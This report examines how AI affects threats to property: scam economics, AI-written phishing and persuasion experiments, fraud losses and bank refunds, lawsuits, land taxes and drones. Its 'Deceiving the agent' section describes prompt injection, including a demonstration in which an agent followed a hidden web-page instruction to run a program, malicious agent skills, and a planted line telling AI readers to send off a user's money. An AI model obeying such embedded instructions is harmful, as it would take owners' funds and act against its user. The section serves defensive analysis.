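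The scammer then has less need for a ridiculous story. In this invented example, a believable email gets 100 times as many replies as an absurd one but only ten times as many victims:

| Email | Replies | Victims | Profit at $20 per conversation | Profit at $0.20 per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 100 | 2 | $2,000 | $3,980 |
| Believable | 10,000 | 20 | −$160,000 | $38,000 |

When scammers need people to talk to victims, they earn more by sending an absurd email than a believable one. With cheap AI doing the talking, the believable email earns almost ten times as much as the absurd one, and it deceives people who would have dismissed the absurd one. Careful owners may have been safe partly because scammers couldn't afford to talk to so many of them.

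Herley also found that, in his model, making victims ten times rarer can cut the number a scammer finds by a factor of 1,000. This suggests a defense in which AI agents pose as victims and answer scam emails. Suppose each conversation costs the scammer $0.20, and one real reply in 1,000 leads to a $2,000 payment, so a real reply is worth $2 on average. If defenders send 19 fake replies for every real one, the average value of a reply falls to $0.10, which is less than the conversation costs.

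But if the fake victims also cost $0.20 per conversation, defenders spend $3.80 for every real reply to prevent an average loss of $2. That is worthwhile only if the scammers give up, so that defenders can stop sending most of the fake replies. Scammers could also use AI to spot the fake victims.

### Experiments with phishing and fundraising

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link, reveal a password or send money. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested personalized phishing on 101 people recruited mostly around universities. The participants expected targeted marketing emails. For one group, an AI tool searched for public information about each person and wrote an email based on it.

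In one experiment, 54 percent of people who received a personalized phishing email written by AI clicked the link. The rate was the same for emails by human experts, 56 percent for AI emails that a person had checked, and 12 percent for ordinary phishing. Researching one person and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the AI tool did both for about four cents. Each group had only about 25 people, too few to tell whether AI was slightly better or worse than the experts. But AI was much better than ordinary phishing, at least with students and researchers who had signed up to receive emails.

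To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to a successful theft, a rate they borrowed from legitimate online marketing, and that each theft brings in $136. At Russian wages, a human expert would then lose about $1 per email, while the AI tool would make about $1.58. A thief would recover the estimated $16,120 cost of developing the tool after 10,213 targets, or after 54,123 at the lowest rate they considered, 0.6 percent.

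The estimate excludes the time needed to turn a click into money. In Herley's model, dealing with people after they respond is the largest cost, so the estimate probably makes both methods look more profitable than they are.

In three of the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people tried to change strangers' views on political questions in conversation. The AI models were more persuasive than every group of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters shifted agreement by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more.

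In the fourth experiment, participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

So AI can be better than professionals at getting strangers to give up small sums. But the charity was real, the participants were in a paid study, and nobody could lose more than £1. A thief has to get a stranger's attention and then ask for far more, such as a pension, and a person who gives 21 pence to a famous charity might still hang up.

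More worryingly, participants were largely unable to tell when their partner was making false claims, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. A swindler who lets an AI model invent facts may therefore persuade victims about as well as one who sticks to true claims.

The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI model to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. So AI may have less of an advantage in phone calls, where a listener can't take in 294 words at once. A caller who can imitate a relative's voice does have a different advantage, though.

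The effects also faded. About four and a half months after the fundraising chats, neither the AI model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. That fading doesn't help a victim who has already paid. It might be a reason to delay large payments, but the experiment doesn't show whether the effect fades within a day or only over several months, and a scammer can keep talking to the victim during the delay.

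### Reported losses

People reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26 percent more than the year before. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) attributes $17.7 billion of that, or 85 percent, to fraud. According to the FBI, investment scams caused the largest losses, at $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which criminals use a company's email to divert its payments, was second at $3 billion.

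The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. The trade publication PPC Land reports that 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. That is about 4 percent of all reported losses.

The true share could be much higher. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks the figure may be too low. People usually can't tell whether AI wrote a well-written email they receive, and many victims never report a scam. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a floor, but it may not be one, since a complaint might mention AI only because the scammer was selling a fake AI trading program.

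The average loss in complaints that mentioned AI was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't mean that AI doubles the amount a scam takes, because investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and these scams take large sums with or without AI. Their average loss was almost $118,000 per complaint.

In Britain, losses to authorised fraud rose 19 percent in 2025 to £576.4 million, while losses to unauthorised fraud fell 5 percent to £703.4 million. UK Finance sorts these losses by type of scam, so its figures don't show how much AI contributed. Better security may have pushed thieves from breaking into accounts to deceiving their owners, which would explain the opposite trends, but one year of figures can't establish that.

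The average authorised fraud took about £2,300 and the average unauthorised one about £180. Banks record a loss only after somebody confirms the fraud, so the 2025 figures include some investment and romance scams that began years earlier. Part of the increase may therefore come from scams that began before the latest AI models existed.

### Checking messages and payments

AI can both write phishing emails and detect them. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails, and it identified 97.25 percent of them. It also flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails in the test, but 18 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flagged 4 percent of legitimate emails would pass all 18 almost half the time.

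If the detection rate held in practice, it could make much phishing unprofitable. With the middle estimate of how often clicks turn into thefts, an AI-written email brings in about $1.72. A filter that stops 97.25 percent of these emails cuts this to less than five cents, slightly below the cost of writing and sending each email. Heiding and colleagues nevertheless think language models increase the incentive to attack far more than they help defenders. That may be true where people have no such filter, or where thieves can keep rewriting an email until it passes a copy of the filter.

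Banks also check payments. British banks stopped 70 pence of every £1 that criminals tried to take through unauthorised fraud in 2025, according to UK Finance, but a payment the customer wants to make is harder to stop. Checking that the account name matches the intended recipient can help when a criminal poses as a solicitor and sends new bank details for a house deposit. The share of authorised fraud losses that comes from scams redirecting payments in this way has fallen from over half in 2020 to under a quarter.

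Name checks and warnings work poorly when the victim trusts the recipient and knows their name. In an investment scam, the account belongs to the person or company the victim means to pay. Scammers often ask for small sums first, so later payments look less unusual. Victims lost £437 million to investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams in 2025, 35 percent more than in 2024. A bank generally sees only the payments, but a defensive agent that reads its user's messages could notice the scam weeks before the first payment.

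People can also interrupt a scam by delaying the payment. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect fraud call the police. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid £16,000 for work on their gutters came to a branch for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van. The staff called the police, who arrested both roofers.

The scheme prevented £58.8 million in losses in 2025 through 12,034 emergency calls, or about £4,900 per call. But it requires the customer to be in a branch. Online payments would have to rely on a delay instead, and a victim the fraudster has coached well may wait until the delay ends.

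### Making banks refund the victims

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised fraud. Seers reports for Reuters that no other country requires this. The bank that sends the money and the bank that receives it share the cost. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) lists a maximum refund of £85,000 and a £100 excess that the victim may have to bear.

The rule gives banks a reason to prevent fraud. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is a £5,000 scam, so the average loss is 50 pence per payment. A bank that has to refund every victim saves money with any check that stops these scams for less than 50 pence per payment, but it may not want to spend even ten pence if customers bear the loss. The receiving bank also needs an incentive, because it is the one that can notice a new customer collecting money from strangers.

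An independent review found that Britain's policies on authorised fraud produced a net benefit in their first year. Losses fell by £73 million, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The 19 percent rise in UK Finance's figures covers a different period, and some payments fall outside the refund rule. The consumer group Which? points to sharp increases in scams using international transfers and transfers within the same bank, neither of which the rule covers. Some thieves may have moved to those payments because banks guard them less closely, as some car thieves in Mexico moved to unprotected cars.

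Banks refunded 88 percent of the losses covered by the rule in its first year. In 2025, they returned £354.3 million, about 61 percent of all authorised fraud losses. A family that loses £200,000 to an investment scam can't count on getting back more than £85,000.

A refund also takes nothing from the thief. In the break-even condition, the scam is just as profitable whether the customer or the bank bears the loss, and it becomes less profitable only if the bank responds by stopping more payments. Refunds may make some customers less careful, though the excess gives them a small reason to stay careful.

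UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to share the cost, since 66 percent of authorised fraud cases begin online and another 17 percent by phone or text. It has an obvious interest in this because it represents the banks, but a social media company paid to run a fraudulent advert currently has less reason to remove it than the bank has to stop the payment. When UK Finance shared intelligence with one large platform, the platform detected 30 percent more fraudulent adverts.

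### Deceiving the agent

A thief who can't fool the owner might be able to fool the owner's AI agent. An agent reads web pages, emails and invoices while it works, and it may mistake something written in them for an instruction from its user. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm HiddenLayer using OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents. The firm asked its agent to summarize some web pages. One page contained an instruction to download and run a program, and the agent followed it.

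As a joke, Buterin included an example in his own post. In the middle of a paragraph, he tells any AI model reading it to find its user's digital money and send it away.

Przymus and colleagues' misleading bug reports and Horizon3's decoys fooled AI systems most of the time, but neither experiment tested an agent that handles a family's money. HiddenLayer's demonstration shows only that the attack is possible. Tricks like these could succeed far less often against a well-protected payment agent.

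Even a low rate could be dangerous because many households would use the same agent. Scammers have to search for gullible people, the central problem in Herley's model. Someone attacking a popular agent could instead practice on their own copy until a hidden instruction worked, then put it where thousands of other copies would read it. The developer could fix the weakness for everyone at once, so the damage would depend on how quickly anybody noticed the attack.

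Attackers can also deceive an agent through its add-ons. Agents often use "skills", which are text files, sometimes with programs attached, that teach them a new task. Buterin quotes security researchers who found malicious instructions in roughly 15 percent of the skills they had seen. At that rate, someone who installed five skills at random would have a 56 percent chance of getting at least one malicious one. People don't choose at random, and widely used skills are probably safer than obscure ones, but an ordinary owner is unlikely to spot a malicious instruction by reading the file.

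A thief could also pose as the user. OpenClaw agents could add new communication channels and change their own basic instructions without asking a person to confirm. An attacker who got an agent to accept a new channel could use it to send orders that seemed to come from the user, and the agent might follow them while trying to do what its user wanted. Criminals already use faked video to open bank accounts in other people's names, so a familiar face or voice would be weak proof of identity.

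### Requiring two approvals

Buterin limits what his agent can do alone. He wrote a program that lets it read his email and messages but send messages by itself only to him. When it tries to write to anyone else, a window appears and he has to approve the message. He also runs most of his AI work inside a sandbox, where the model can reach only the files he has chosen.

More generally, Buterin wants both a person and an AI model to approve any risky action, with the person able to overrule the model only after a delay or some extra effort. He hopes the two will fail in different ways. People get distracted and don't study databases of past scams, while models make mistakes and attackers can design tricks specifically for them.

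Adding a model's check to a person's helps less when the same scams fool both. Suppose scams fool the person 5 percent of the time and the model 3 percent. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.15 percent of scams fool both. But if 40 percent of the scams that fool the person also fool the model, 2 percent fool both, about 13 times as many. A forged invoice that closely matches a real one might well fool both.

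Approvals also take time. If an agent sends 40 messages a day and its user spends ten seconds checking each one, the checking takes about 40 hours a year. Many people would start approving messages without reading them, and the rule would then give them little more protection than the model alone.

Buterin thinks it reasonable to let an agent spend up to $100 a day without asking. This saves the owner from approving every small purchase, but a thief who secretly controlled the agent for a month could take about $3,000. He also advises limiting the number of transactions and the data attached to them, since a hijacked agent could use them to leak private information.

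Buterin warns readers not to copy his setup and assume it is secure. It needs an expensive laptop and much technical skill, and the model he runs at home is weaker than the best ones online. When it failed at a difficult programming task, he gave the task to Claude. An owner who wants the strongest scam checker may have to send private messages to an AI company, and Buterin is trying to avoid sharing data that way.

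The agent's approval matters most when the scammer has already convinced the owner. An owner who believes he has found an excellent investment will approve the payment and may see his agent's objection as a mistake. Letting the agent block the payment permanently would take away his control over his own money, but if he can overrule the agent after a day, the scammer only has to keep him convinced for one more day.

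## Law: taking property through courts, claims and rules

Legal exploitation is the use of valid procedures to get property or a settlement without a fair claim to it. Unlike a scam, which requires the owner or the owner's agent to believe something false, it can work even on an owner who understands what is happening. A small landlord may know that a claim against her is baseless and still pay to end it, because winning would cost more.

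| Method | Example | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak claims filed in bulk | 1,000 landlords each get a lawsuit over a trivial fault in an advert | A cheap answer, or a penalty for baseless claims |
| False filings against title | Someone records a forged deed or an invented debt against a house | A check before the registry records it, or a court order afterwards |
| Contract terms the owner can't assess | A repair loan lets the lender claim the house after one late payment | Someone who reads the contract before the owner signs |
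| Unforeseen gaps in the law | An old drafting error turns out to invalidate thousands of land transfers | A new law |
| Changes to the rules | A legislature raises property tax beyond what some owners can pay | Voters, or a constitutional limit |

Most taxes pay for things that owners want, including courts and land registries, so a rule change isn't always exploitation. But an owner can lose a house to a new rule, and a court is less likely to give it back than if it had been taken with a forged deed.

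### Paying to end a worthless claim

Suppose the landlord is certain to win, but answering the claim would cost her $5,000 that she can't recover. If the claimant offers to drop it for $3,000, paying saves her $2,000. The claimant can therefore get money from a worthless claim, as long as the landlord believes the case will go ahead if she refuses.

Suppose AI cuts the cost of filing a claim to $50 and the cost of answering one to $100. The landlord would pay at most $100 to settle, so the claimant can make at most $50. If only filing gets cheaper, the landlord is as vulnerable as before and will probably face more claims.

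| Cost of filing | Cost of answering | Most the owner would pay | Claimant's largest profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| $50 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $4,950 |
| $50 | $100 | $100 | $50 |

The profit on a successful claim hardly changes between the first two rows, but cheaper claims let the claimant afford many more failures. If landlords who pay give the claimant $3,000 each, a claimant who spends $1,000 per claim breaks even when one landlord in three pays. At $50 per claim, one in 60 is enough.

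Answering a claim could stay expensive for the landlord even if her AI agent drafts the reply for a few dollars. She may still have to hand over documents, attend hearings and pay a lawyer. In US federal court, a company generally needs a lawyer to appear, while a person suing it can appear without one. If she ignores the claim, the court may award the claimant the full claim by default.

A company that gets hundreds of claims has a reason to fight them all, because paying one claimant attracts others. A household usually gets only one claim, so it gains little from a reputation for fighting.

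Courts can change these sums by making the loser pay the winner's costs. If the claimant can pay, the landlord gets her $5,000 back and has no reason to settle. If she has only a 50 percent chance of collecting, she would still pay up to $2,500 to avoid the case. The rule also deters honest claimants. A tenant with a 60 percent chance of recovering a $3,000 deposit has an expected gain of $1,800 from suing, but his 40 percent chance of owing $5,000 is an expected loss of $2,000.

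Filing fees make bulk claims more expensive. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, put the fee for a federal lawsuit at $405, about double the median in state courts. Adding that fee to claims that otherwise cost $50 each raises the share of landlords who would have to pay $3,000 for the claims to break even from 1.7 percent to about 15 percent. But honest claimants pay the fee too, and courts waive it for people who can't afford it. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found waivers in about 36 percent of recent federal cases that people brought without a lawyer.

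Sanctions do more to separate good claims from bad ones. A 2 percent chance of a $20,000 fine adds $400 to the expected cost of each worthless claim, about as much as the filing fee, but little to the cost of an honest one. However, a judge must first spend time identifying the worthless claims.

### More people in court without lawyers

Federal civil cases involving people without lawyers averaged about 23,000 a year from 2005 to 2022, or 11 percent of the total. The number reached 41,490 in 2025, or 16.8 percent, according to Shah and Levy, who leave out cases brought by prisoners. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 for 2026 as of May.

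Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers. Cases in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases in which only the defendant had none fell slightly. The growth was concentrated in types of case that people often brought without a lawyer even before AI, such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases. There was very little growth in patent cases and other specialized fields.

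These cases take about as long to resolve as before, but they involve more paperwork. By the second quarter of 2025, they averaged 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Because there were also more cases, total docket entries per court rose by 158 percent.

AI probably explains part of the increase. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 federal complaints, and it flagged 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The share may be even higher in state courts, which handle most American lawsuits. Stanford researchers found signs of AI in over a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

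But people may also be suing more for other reasons. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that many households have since fallen behind on their debts. The federal government has also dropped many consumer protection cases, so some people may have had to sue for themselves. The response also questions whether AI detectors work well on legal documents. Shah and Levy argue that the increase would be hard to explain without AI, but they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

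AI doesn't seem to help plaintiffs win. Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that showed strong signs of AI drafting with others from the same period. The flagged complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest. Plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

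These win rates leave out settlements. A claimant who brings worthless claims and loses every judgment could still profit if enough owners pay to settle. According to Georgetown Law, Shah and Levy's data show people without lawyers settling 3 percent more of the time than before ChatGPT. That could mean their claims have improved, or that defendants are paying to settle more weak ones.

### Better access or more abuse

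Making legal claims cheaper can protect property. *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI* (2025) argues that America's legal system works for disputes worth about $50,000 or more, because lawyers will take those cases. A family that loses $5,000 to a dishonest builder may have no practical way to recover it. If AI cuts the cost of suing to $50, the builder has less reason to cheat the next customer.

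The people using AI to draft complaints don't look like professional abusers. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4 percent of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2 percent of the other complaints. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes a father with no legal training who used AI to draft complaints with his son and has had some early success.

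Judges disagree about how much trouble AI is causing. In Law360 Pulse's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*, a Washington state judge says people who used to file one or two motions can now "file 10 motions in 20 minutes." The chief federal judge in Washington, D.C., hasn't noticed many more people without lawyers on his docket, and he finds their filings somewhat more coherent. Other judges complain of long arguments about laws that don't apply.

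There are also some signs of deliberate abuse. California has already added more than twice as many people to its list of vexatious litigants in 2026 as it did in 2022, and Texas nearly three times as many. These lists cover people who repeatedly bring meritless or harassing cases, so they won't include someone who files one bad claim with a chatbot's encouragement.

An honest but mistaken claim can cost an owner as much as an abusive one. Justice Adam Hatcher, president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes over dismissals, asked an AI model what he could do after losing his job. QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit* (2026) reports that he had a finished application in ten minutes, and that the model had invented a whole story from a few facts. According to Dynamic Business, it suggested he could expect $15,000 to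 $40,000. A worker who believes that estimate may refuse a fair offer, and a small employer may then have to pay for a hearing.

Australia's Fair Work Commission received a little over 30,000 applications a year until about 2023. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* reports 44,039 in the ten months to April 2026. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that Hatcher, the commission's president, considers AI the only reasonable explanation for most of the growth, partly because so many applications contain AI-generated language.

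Tribunals of this kind don't routinely make losers pay costs. But the commission ordered a former Aldi worker to pay A$1,230 after he relied on AI-generated arguments in a case he should have known was doomed, according to Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*. The penalty is small, but many times the $50 cost of filing in the settlement example. Courts elsewhere have warned claimants, struck out their claims or limited what they can file.

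Companies can also use AI to file claims in bulk. Georgetown Law says a handful of companies bring most predatory debt cases and aim to win by default, when the debtor doesn't answer. An AI agent acting for the debtor could be especially useful here, because the company has to prove its case if the agent notices the claim, checks whether the debt is real and files a simple answer on time.

People sometimes sue to keep their property. American homeowners have brought AI-drafted suits against the companies that collect their mortgage payments. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, Lee (2026) reports that lawyers have found made-up citations and long-discredited arguments throughout these suits. Such a suit may delay a foreclosure that the lender is entitled to carry out, and other borrowers may pay for the delay through higher interest rates.

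Health insurers and patients can also use AI against each other. In 2023, families sued the American insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used a faulty algorithm to cut off elderly patients' care. The company denied that the software made coverage decisions. Patients can use AI to write appeals. If an insurer wrongly refuses to pay $400, many patients will give up when an appeal takes a day's work, but they have much less reason to when it takes ten minutes. But faster appeals help patients only if somebody independent decides them, because an insurer's software could reject appeals as quickly as it rejects claims.

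### Forged deeds and unread contracts

Many American land registries record a deed if it appears to be in the right form, without checking whether the owner signed it. A forged deed generally doesn't transfer ownership, but the true owner may need a lawsuit to clear the record, and the thief may have sold or mortgaged the house by then. AI can make the thief's forged identity documents and emails more convincing.

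It's hard to tell whether AI has made deed fraud more common. The FBI's real estate category also includes rental and timeshare scams, so its totals don't measure deed fraud alone. A registry could prevent much of the harm by contacting the owner at an address already on file and waiting a week before recording a deed. Honest sellers would have to wait too, but most house sales take much longer than a week.

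AI may help owners most with contracts. Suppose a clause in a repair loan has a 1 percent chance of costing a family $20,000, or $200 on average. Few families would pay a lawyer $500 to look for it, but an AI agent might find it for a dollar. The lender could respond by using AI to write clauses that seem harmless separately but are costly together. The family can then ask for a simpler contract or go to another lender, unless every lender uses the same terms.

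### Gaps that nobody noticed

A flaw in the law can remain hidden for decades, as a flaw in software can. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) gives the example of the Australian Constitution, which has barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901. In 2017, several members turned out to be citizens of other countries, some without knowing it. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, and the government temporarily lost its majority in the lower house.

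Sadler and Sherburn define a legal zero-day by five conditions. Someone must discover something new about how a law works or how several laws interact. The discovery must take effect immediately, without a lawsuit or an official's decision. It must come from outside the legal system, cause significant disruption, and take weeks or months to repair.

This definition leaves out most ways people use the law to take property. It excludes weak claims, which have no legal effect without a lawsuit, and new taxes, which come from inside the legal system. A property example that would fit is the discovery that a registry had used an invalid form for ten years, leaving thousands of families unsure whether they owned their houses. The flaw could give former owners a reason to claim the houses back, though it wouldn't automatically transfer ownership to anyone.

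To test whether AI could find flaws like these, Sadler and Sherburn asked lawyers to plant them in real legislation. In one case, a lawyer slightly narrowed some definitions, so that conduct the law was meant to forbid became legal. The new wording would have looked normal even to lawyers who knew the law fairly well. Six AI models then read the original and altered versions and tried to explain the flaw.

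Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 10 percent, and o4-mini lowest, at 1.85 percent. Gemini's margin of error was 13.5 percentage points either way, so the test results aren't precise enough to show which model was better. Having both versions and shortened legislation made the task easier than searching real law. But each puzzle had only one correct answer, while real law may contain many flaws. The models date from mid-2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI can find now.

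The security writer Bruce Schneier described a broader version of this danger in "The Coming AI Hackers" (2021). He defines a hack as something that a system's rules allow but its designers didn't intend or anticipate. Tax loopholes fit this definition, and accountants already search for them. Schneier expects AI to search much faster and to find loopholes that people wouldn't think of, because AI doesn't share their unspoken assumptions. He describes a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded it for not hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on the back.

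Lawmakers could run the same kind of search on a bill before they pass it. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes an AI tool, built by Stanford researchers, that searched 500 million words of state law for obsolete reporting requirements. A similar tool might look for loopholes. Fixing a law would still take longer than patching most software, because a legislature has to agree on the fix and people who profit from a loophole will lobby to keep it.

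### When the government changes the rules

Governments can tax property, regulate it in ways that reduce its value, or expropriate it, which means taking ownership by legal order. If a city bans short-term rentals, a holiday flat may fall in value from $300,000 to $200,000. The owner keeps the title and often gets no compensation.

The American Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes property for public use. In 2005, the Supreme Court allowed the city of New London, Connecticut, to take Susette Kelo's house for a private development that was supposed to create jobs and raise tax revenue. If AI companies can use land far more productively than families can, governments may be more tempted to take homes this way. Compensation at the market price doesn't cover any extra value a home has to its owner.

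A land tax could push owners off their land without taking title to it. Some supporters, following the nineteenth-century American writer Henry George, want to tax land on what it would earn in its most profitable use, however the owner uses it. Suppose a family's lot would rent for $10,000 a year as a home but $200,000 as a site for servers. If the tax takes 90 percent of the higher figure, the family owes $180,000 a year. A family living on $40,000 a year from its shares would have to sell.

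The family might not end up poorer. A buyer who wants a 5 percent return would pay $400,000 for the remaining $20,000 a year, twice what the lot was worth as a place to live. But if the tax takes all of the $200,000, the lot has no sale value, and the family has to find somewhere else to live when AIs can outbid it for land. A tax on energy or raw materials could have the same effect on people who own no land, since everybody needs food and heat.

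Owners might keep up with the tax if their shares grow along with the AI economy. Suppose a family's tax starts at $5,000 a year and its income from shares at $40,000. If both grow at the same rate, the tax always takes an eighth of the income. If the tax grows by 20 percent a year and the income by 10 percent, the tax takes all of the income after about 24 years. Much would also depend on who gets the revenue. If the government divided it equally among people, most of them could gain from a tax that fell mainly on land used by AIs.

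People can prevent a ruinous land tax as long as they hold the votes. In 1978, Californians amended their constitution to limit property tax to about 1 percent of a home's assessed value, which can rise by no more than 2 percent a year until the home is sold. Under that limit, a $5,000 tax would reach about $8,000 after 24 years, instead of almost $400,000. After the Kelo decision, more than 40 states passed laws restricting similar takings.

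Voters can also remove such limits. People who own little might vote for a heavy land tax if they expected to receive the revenue, and the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could help persuade them. The limits would also be weaker if AIs could vote, or if a government funded mostly by AI companies stopped responding to its citizens. AIs that own property might support constitutional limits too, but they might prefer ones that protect servers but not houses.

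A defensive agent can't stop a valid law from taking property, because the law determines what the owner owns. If a thief records a forged deed, the agent can help prove that the owner never signed it, but it has no such defense when a legislature transfers the land by a valid law. The agent can still check whether officials followed the rules, claim exemptions, argue for more compensation, or warn the owner early enough to vote or sell. It could also hide the key to a crypto wallet from the tax authority, but the owner would still owe the tax and might go to prison for evading it. The agent can't hide a house from the state, because the registry will record the new owner whatever the agent does.

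## Force: robots, drones and the power of the state

If a family refuses to leave its house after the land registry records a new owner, police or soldiers have to remove them. A gang with no legal claim would have to do the same. Drones have made it much cheaper to destroy property from a distance, but seizing and holding property takes more than the ability to destroy it.

| Property | To destroy it | To seize it | To hold it |
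|---|---|---|---|
| House | Burn it down or blow it up | Remove the people living there | Keep them out, and keep courts and police from helping them |
| Power station | Damage a few transformers | Take control of the site | Find staff, fuel and paying customers |
| Farmland | Burn the crops or lay mines | Drive off the farmer | Work the land and guard it until harvest |
| Shares | Ruin the company | Threaten the owner into signing them over | Get the share register and the courts to accept the new holder |

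A thief can't profit from burning down a house, however cheap the drone, because he has nothing left to keep. Seizing the house can lose him money too. Suppose it would rent for $20,000 a year, and guards to keep the owner out cost $50,000 a year. The thief then loses $30,000 a year, even if the seizure itself cost him nothing. If machine guards cost $5,000 a year, he makes $15,000 a year. Cheap robots that can hold a building could therefore threaten ownership more than cheap drones that can blow one up.

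A gang can make money by threatening to destroy property, even if destroying it would earn them nothing. If a gang threatens to burn a warehouse worth $500,000 and the uninsured owner thinks the gang has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, he might pay up to $100,000 to end the threat. The gang doesn't have to occupy or sell anything, but it has to collect the money without getting caught and convince the owner that it won't come back for more.

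Russia has used drones this way against Ukraine. *The Geography of Coercion* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes the Russian air campaign as an attempt to make resistance so harmful to Ukraine that it accepts Russia's terms. Russia launched about 55,000 long-range drones in 2025, when regional damage reports reached 1,553, up from 358 in 2023. One night's attack in December left more than a million people without power. Yet the front line has moved little since the first year of the war, and the strikes haven't forced a quick settlement. A warehouse owner would probably give in much sooner, since he has no army or allies.

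### Drones and conquest

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) disputed some analysts' earlier view that drones would give attackers the advantage in war. They studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and treated air war as a contest between hiding and finding. They argued that drones are vulnerable to attack from the air and the ground, need expensive equipment and trained operators, and can fail when an enemy hides its forces. In an earlier report on the same wars, Calcara, Gilli and Gilli (2021) found that drones had not shifted the balance toward offense or narrowed the gap between strong and weak armies.

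Part of this case has become less convincing. Being easy to shoot down matters less for a drone that is cheap and was never meant to return. The argument about hiding also applies less to property owners than to armies, because a house or an electrical substation can't be moved into a forest the way a tank can.

Their doubts about conquest have held up better. War on the Rocks' *Drones Are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine but in an Evolutionary Fashion* (2024) argues that drones have not fundamentally changed war. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the military analyst Amos Fox, who considers drones strategically irrelevant in long land campaigns because they can't take territory, hold ground or protect a population.

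Fox goes too far, since drones can at least stop other people from using land. CSIS describes a "kill zone" in Ukraine that reaches up to 30 kilometers from the front, where soldiers survive in small, isolated teams. The zone makes it hard for an invader to advance, but a farmer whose fields lie inside it may still own land that nobody can work.

### What it costs to stop a drone

The Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself, is the main long-range attack drone in the war in Ukraine. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimated its price at $35,000. Fewer than one in ten hit their targets between September 2022 and December 2024, so Russia spent about $350,000 per target struck, roughly a third of what it spent per target with its most cost-effective missile.

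Shooting down a Shahed drone with an American Patriot missile costs more than $3 million, at least 85 times as much as the drone itself. In March 2026, Iran attacked the Gulf states with large waves of drones after American and Israeli strikes. In Military Times' *Iran can still fire drones and missiles* (2026), an analyst said Gulf states may have spent $20 to $28 on defensive fire for every dollar Iran spent on drones. By its own count, the United Arab Emirates intercepted 876 of 941 drones.

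Ukraine has since made drone defense much cheaper by sending small drones to ram Shaheds or explode beside them. Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) gives a price of $3,000 to $5,000 each and a claimed success rate above 60 percent. But in February these interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed a little over 1,500 drones, or about one for every four sorties. If every sortie used up a $4,000 interceptor, each kill would have cost about $17,000, still less than half the price of a Shahed. Some of the drones destroyed, however, were cheaper models.

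The price of an interceptor also excludes the radar and the crew. *Реактивные "Шахеды" изменяют цену защиты* (2026), an analysis by the Ukrainian business site Delo.ua, gives a hypothetical example in which a unit uses 200 interceptors at $10,000 each to bring down 100 drones and spends another $400,000 on detection, staff and upkeep, for a total cost of $24,000 per drone brought down.

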